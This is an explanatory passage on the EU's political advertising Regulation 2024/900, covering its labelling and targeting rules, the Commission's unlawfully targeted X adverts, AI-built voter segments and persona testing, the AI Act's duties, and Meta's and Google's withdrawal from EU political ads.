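Every paid advert, online or on paper, needs a label stating that it is political, who is behind it, which election or law it concerns and whether anyone targeted it. The label leads to a longer notice, which gives:

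- the sponsor, whoever controls the sponsor, and the payer if that is somebody else
- the amount spent, and whether the money came from public or private sources, inside or outside the EU
- the dates and, where possible, the number of views
- for a targeted advert, the groups it was aimed at, the kinds of personal data used, the reasons for choosing those groups, and whether AI helped to target or deliver it

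Farah would therefore learn from her notice that the party aimed this version at people with large mortgages, but the notice need not mention the other nine versions. To find those, she would use a public repository of all online political adverts in the EU, similar to the advert library campaigners want for Britain. The largest platforms must make each advert available there as soon as they publish it, other publishers have 72 hours, and the adverts stay for seven years. But the repository did not exist when the rules took effect, and according to the draft guidance, publishers' duties towards it begin only when it opens.

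Journalists, researchers, campaign groups and rival parties can also ask the companies involved for the information, and the companies have a month to reply.

### Consent, profiling and young people

A party or platform may use personal data to target an online political advert only if it meets three conditions:

1. It collected the data from the person concerned. Data from a broker does not qualify.
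2. The person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. It does no profiling with special category data, which includes political opinions.

The third condition applies even when a person consents. If Farah ticks a box letting the party use her email address to show her adverts, the party can upload the address to a platform, but it cannot first sort its list by predicted vote. A website must offer people who refuse consent an equivalent way to use it without political adverts, and it must not keep asking them if their browser signals a refusal.

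Parties can still send newsletters to members, former members and subscribers without meeting these conditions. The exemption does not apply if the party selects who gets which message, so sending a different newsletter to each of ten segments would not be exempt.

The Regulation also bans targeting people whom the advertiser knows, with reasonable certainty, to be at least a year below the voting age. In Ireland, where the voting age is 18, a party could seek consent from a 17-year-old but could not target a 16-year-old. The ban would not cover a 16-year-old in Austria, where people vote at 16. Advertisers do not have to collect extra data to check anyone's age, so the ban does little to protect teenagers whose age they can plausibly claim not to know.

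An organisation that breaks the labelling rules can be fined up to 6% of its annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. Breaches of the targeting rules carry the same fines as the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Commission's own adverts on X

In the EU, as in Britain, an advertiser shares responsibility for targeting that a platform carries out. In an earlier case, the European Commission, which had proposed the new rules in 2021, was found to share this responsibility.

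The European Commission's home affairs department used adverts on X to promote its proposed law against child sexual abuse. Opponents call the proposal "chat control" because it could lead to the scanning of private messages. PPC Land's *European data watchdog finds EU Commission illegally targeted political ads on X* reports that the adverts ran from 15 to 28 September 2023 and appeared more than 600,000 times. The Commission aimed them at Dutch speakers in the Netherlands and excluded users who had interacted with keywords including "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland" (AfD, a German far-right party) and religious terms.

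None of these words is a political opinion, since people type "brexit" to support it, to attack it or to complain about passport queues. But the words still work as stand-ins for opinions. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users sympathise with Eurosceptic parties, and 60 of them have interacted with a listed word, compared with 90 of the other 900.

| | Eurosceptic | Everyone else | Eurosceptic share |
|---|---|---|---|
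| Before the exclusion | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Excluded | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Still in the audience | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |

Most of the people excluded are not Eurosceptics, so the keywords poorly predict whether any one person is. But using them still halves the Eurosceptic share of the audience, which is enough for an advertiser's purposes.

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. According to Euronews (2023), the complaint alleged that the Commission department had targeted people by political views and religious beliefs. noyb accepts that not every category on the list was directly "conservative" or "right-wing", but argues that the only reason to exclude "brexit" is to remove people who sympathise with it.

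On 13 December 2024 the Supervisor agreed that the campaign had broken the law, finding that the Commission had processed the complainant's data, including special category data, "without a valid legal basis". It issued only a reprimand. According to Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data* (2024), the Supervisor saw no point in ordering the Commission to stop because it was no longer using the data.

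The Supervisor applied older data-protection law, under which explicit consent could have made the campaign lawful. Regulation 2024/900 would have prohibited it even with consent. The regulation counts excluding people from an advert's audience as targeting, and it treats an advert meant to influence a new law as political advertising even when an EU institution pays for it. The Supervisor could now fine an institution up to €500,000 a year for such breaches.

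National regulators have reached similar conclusions about parties. *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* (Rijo, 2026) reports decisions dated 24 September 2026 against the four parties, whose Facebook adverts targeted people by political interests in 2021. A case against the AfD was still open. Germany held another federal election before the decisions came, so any votes a party won by breaking the rules would still have counted.

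### An AI-built segment with no names

As in Britain, a segment such as "Stretched Homeowners" involves no personal data if an AI model builds it from anonymous survey tables, so the targeting rules do not apply. The rules apply once a platform uses people's browsing, account details or location history to find members of the segment. A cookie or account number that singles out one person is also personal data, even if nobody knows that person's name.

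| What the party does with the segment | Do the targeting rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Describes it in a strategy paper | No |
| Places adverts beside articles about mortgages | Probably not, if nobody uses personal data |
| Asks a platform to find people who resemble it | Yes |
| Matches it to data from a broker | Yes, and the broker's data makes it unlawful |
| Builds it from predicted votes and targets adverts with it | Yes, and consent cannot make it lawful |
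| Sends addressed leaflets to its members | No, because the rules cover only online adverts, but the GDPR applies |

As in Britain, a campaign cannot avoid the limits by renaming a political segment, and the limits apply even if its guess about a voter is wrong. This comes from one of the Regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it.

A segment that an AI model builds from financial data alone is hard to classify if it happens to match voting closely. A model could also compile hundreds of harmless-looking keywords that together pick out one party's voters. The recital suggests that a party engages in banned profiling if it uses such a segment to sort people by politics. To prove this, a regulator would need to know how the model chose the words, so the duty to keep records of targeting methods matters more for AI-built segments than for ordinary ones.

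The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, has to settle much of this in guidelines. In a discussion paper for an event on 27 March 2026, the EDPB (2026) was still asking companies how they distinguished allowed personalisation from banned profiling. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) records no agreed answer among the 232 participants. Several warned that interests, behaviour and demographic details can indirectly reveal sensitive traits. Participants disagreed about whether advertisers may use an IP address to work out roughly where someone lives, which matters a lot to town council candidates. They also said that political targeting increasingly relies on personality traits inferred from writing style, which language models can easily extract.

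Adverts placed according to the subject of a page are the clearest gap in these limits. A party that puts one message beside Ramadan recipes and another beside a golf report will reach quite different groups without knowing anything about individual readers.

### Testing a message on AI personas

The definition of political advertising includes the "preparation" of a message, so testing a message on AI personas can fall within it. The consequences, if any, depend mostly on who runs the test.

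Party staff who test the ten drafts on a persona of "Stretched Homeowners" are preparing an advert in-house. Only the targeting rules apply to in-house work, and showing a draft to a persona does not address an advert to anybody, so the test itself creates no duties. The GDPR still applies to the personal data of any real people behind the persona.

A firm that the party hires to run the test, however, would probably count as a provider of political advertising services. The Commission's draft guidance lists focus group companies, other research firms, data analysts and political consultants as typical providers, and a firm that sells persona tests and recommends a version does much the same job. It would have to keep records of the service and the fee for seven years and pass them to whoever publishes the advert. The fee should then be part of the total in Farah's notice. She would not learn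 that the firm had tested the advert on a persona, but a journalist could ask the firm what service it had provided.

Companies that provide "purely ancillary" services are exempt if they neither directly influence the content nor control its preparation. A general AI subscription that party staff use to build their own personas would probably qualify, but the same software company could lose the exemption by selling a version designed for campaigns. These conclusions come from the text and the draft, since no court or regulator appears to have ruled on AI personas.

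### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than adverts. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes AI intended to influence the result of an election or the way people vote. The list excludes systems whose output does not reach voters directly, such as tools that organise a campaign or plan its logistics. Companies that build high-risk systems must assess the risks, test the data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible.

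The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2026) discusses specific campaign tools in a paper on guidelines for high-risk systems. Software that targets political adverts counts as high-risk, and so does a chatbot meant to promote a candidate or policy. Tools for managing staff, analysing donors or generating campaign material do not. A persona that only strategists consult would not count as high-risk either, but a model that assigns voters to segments for online adverts probably would.

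The exclusion for generating material is hard to defend in every case. People who receive a letter written by a tool like VoteSpeaker read the model's words almost directly. The best argument for the exclusion is that a campaigner checks the letter first, but that doesn't hold if a party sends thousands of versions that nobody has read.

The Act has separate labelling duties for AI in general:

- Chatbots must let people know that they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious.
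- Companies that make image, sound, video or text generators must add a marker that software can detect.
- Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for satire and art.
- Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

Under the last exception, an AI-written leaflet would usually not need a label if a person had checked it. A video of invented voters in the street would need one, at least if viewers could think the people or the place were real.

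The labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marker. The high-risk duties were also due to apply from 2 August, but in May 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. France will elect a president in spring 2027, so campaigns there can use vote-influencing AI before its makers have to meet the high-risk duties.

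### Why Meta and Google stopped

Google and Meta, the two most important companies subject to the Regulation, had stopped running political adverts in the EU by the time it took effect. Google announced its decision in November 2024. It complained that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to huge numbers of adverts, that there was no dependable data on local elections across 27 countries, and that the technical rules would arrive too late. Meta stopped on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it called the rules unworkable, complained of "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty", and objected that limits on targeting would make adverts less relevant.

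Meta's case against the Regulation is partly reasonable. Its software normally uses personal data to predict which users are most likely to respond to an advert, then shows it to them. The Regulation calls this an "ad-delivery technique" and applies the same consent rules to it as to targeting. Even a political advert meant for every adult in Dublin would therefore need their separate consent, unless Meta switched the prediction off. Smaller publishers told the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that building a consent system cost too much and that separating data for political adverts was often impossible in practice.

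The law did not require any company to stop selling political adverts. Meta could have shown the same advert to everyone in an area, as a billboard does. In *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google are helping the AfD"), the German journalist Ingo Dachwitz (2026) argues that the companies made a calculated choice to ban political adverts rather than comply with the law. Dachwitz thinks politicians should discuss how to make social media more democratic instead of when they can advertise again.

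The size of the possible fines explains much of Meta's decision, without any need to assume a plot. Meta's worldwide revenue was about $164 billion in 2024, so a 6% fine could approach $10 billion. German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026). A company that cares mainly about profit would not risk such a large fine for so little revenue.

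Google had also stopped running political adverts in other countries over much milder rules. It did so in Canada in 2019, when a new law required platforms to keep a register of political adverts. Google said its automated auctions, which choose adverts as a page loads, could not keep such a register up to date. It stopped running them in Brazil in May 2024, after the electoral court there required advert libraries. Meta continued in both countries, which supports Who Targets Me's argument that the EU was wrong to add limits on targeting to a law about transparency. A law limited to transparency might have kept Meta in the EU market, though perhaps not Google. But it would also have left the party free to pick Farah by her predicted vote, subject only to the GDPR, and enforcing the GDPR against the German parties took five years.

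### What campaigns did without paid adverts

Estonian parties moved to unpaid posts. Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) reports that Isamaa, a conservative party, planned to fund videos that people would share by choice ahead of the next parliamentary election. Its secretary-general, Andres Metsoja, said unpaid posts can work better than adverts, which risk becoming background noise. One party figure's gardening and cooking videos were already popular.

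The most discussed evidence comes from Germany. Who Targets Me found that parties' spending on digital adverts was effectively zero before the September 2026 election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. It argues that this probably helped the AfD, which had relied on adverts least. The AfD spent about €385,000 before the 2025 election, only 2.75% of the €14 million total, while the Greens spent roughly ten times as much. Dachwitz's *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026) is less gloomy. It found that the campaigns in eastern Germany seemed more varied without adverts, but that the platforms' algorithms had become more important and reward populism.

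Nobody has shown that the other parties lost votes because of the missing adverts. Field experiments on campaigning usually find tiny effects, and the centre parties could spend the money elsewhere. The pattern also differs between countries. Before Estonia's 2023 election, the nationalist Conservative People's Party spent about €75,000 on Meta adverts in the final month, more than twice as much as Isamaa, so a ban there would hurt a populist-right party most.

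Platforms also target unpaid posts. An algorithm decides who sees each one, and no notice explains why Farah saw it. The EU's Digital Services Act already bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special category data, even with consent, but that ban does not cover unpaid posts. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open the possibility that a recommendation with serious consequences could count as a restricted automated decision. They also tell platforms not to nudge users towards the feed that relies on profiling.

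The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians' adverts still running in September 2026. Meta rejected the adverts when somebody pointed them out. Who Targets Me found a few hundred adverts in Germany that mentioned parties, but they reached few people and hardly any came from official campaigns.

The evidence from Hungary, which voted in April 2026, is more worrying. Liberties, a European civil liberties network, found early signs that the platforms were not enforcing their bans. In its second report, Liberties summarises that first phase, saying that platforms systematically failed to classify political adverts as political and that campaigning appeared to be shifting to less transparent channels. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) also reports systemic failures by the platforms during the election,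 in handling both political adverts and networks of inauthentic accounts.

A political advert that gets past a platform's ban is harder to scrutinise than a legal one. If the sponsor does not declare it as political and the platform's software misses it, it runs without a political label, a notice of who paid for it or a place in the political archive, and the sponsor can use all the ordinary targeting tools. The Commission's draft guidance tries to limit this by requiring even companies that refuse political adverts to ask every advertiser whether an advert is political. But an advertiser who wants to evade the ban will answer no, and the platform only has to challenge answers that are obviously wrong.
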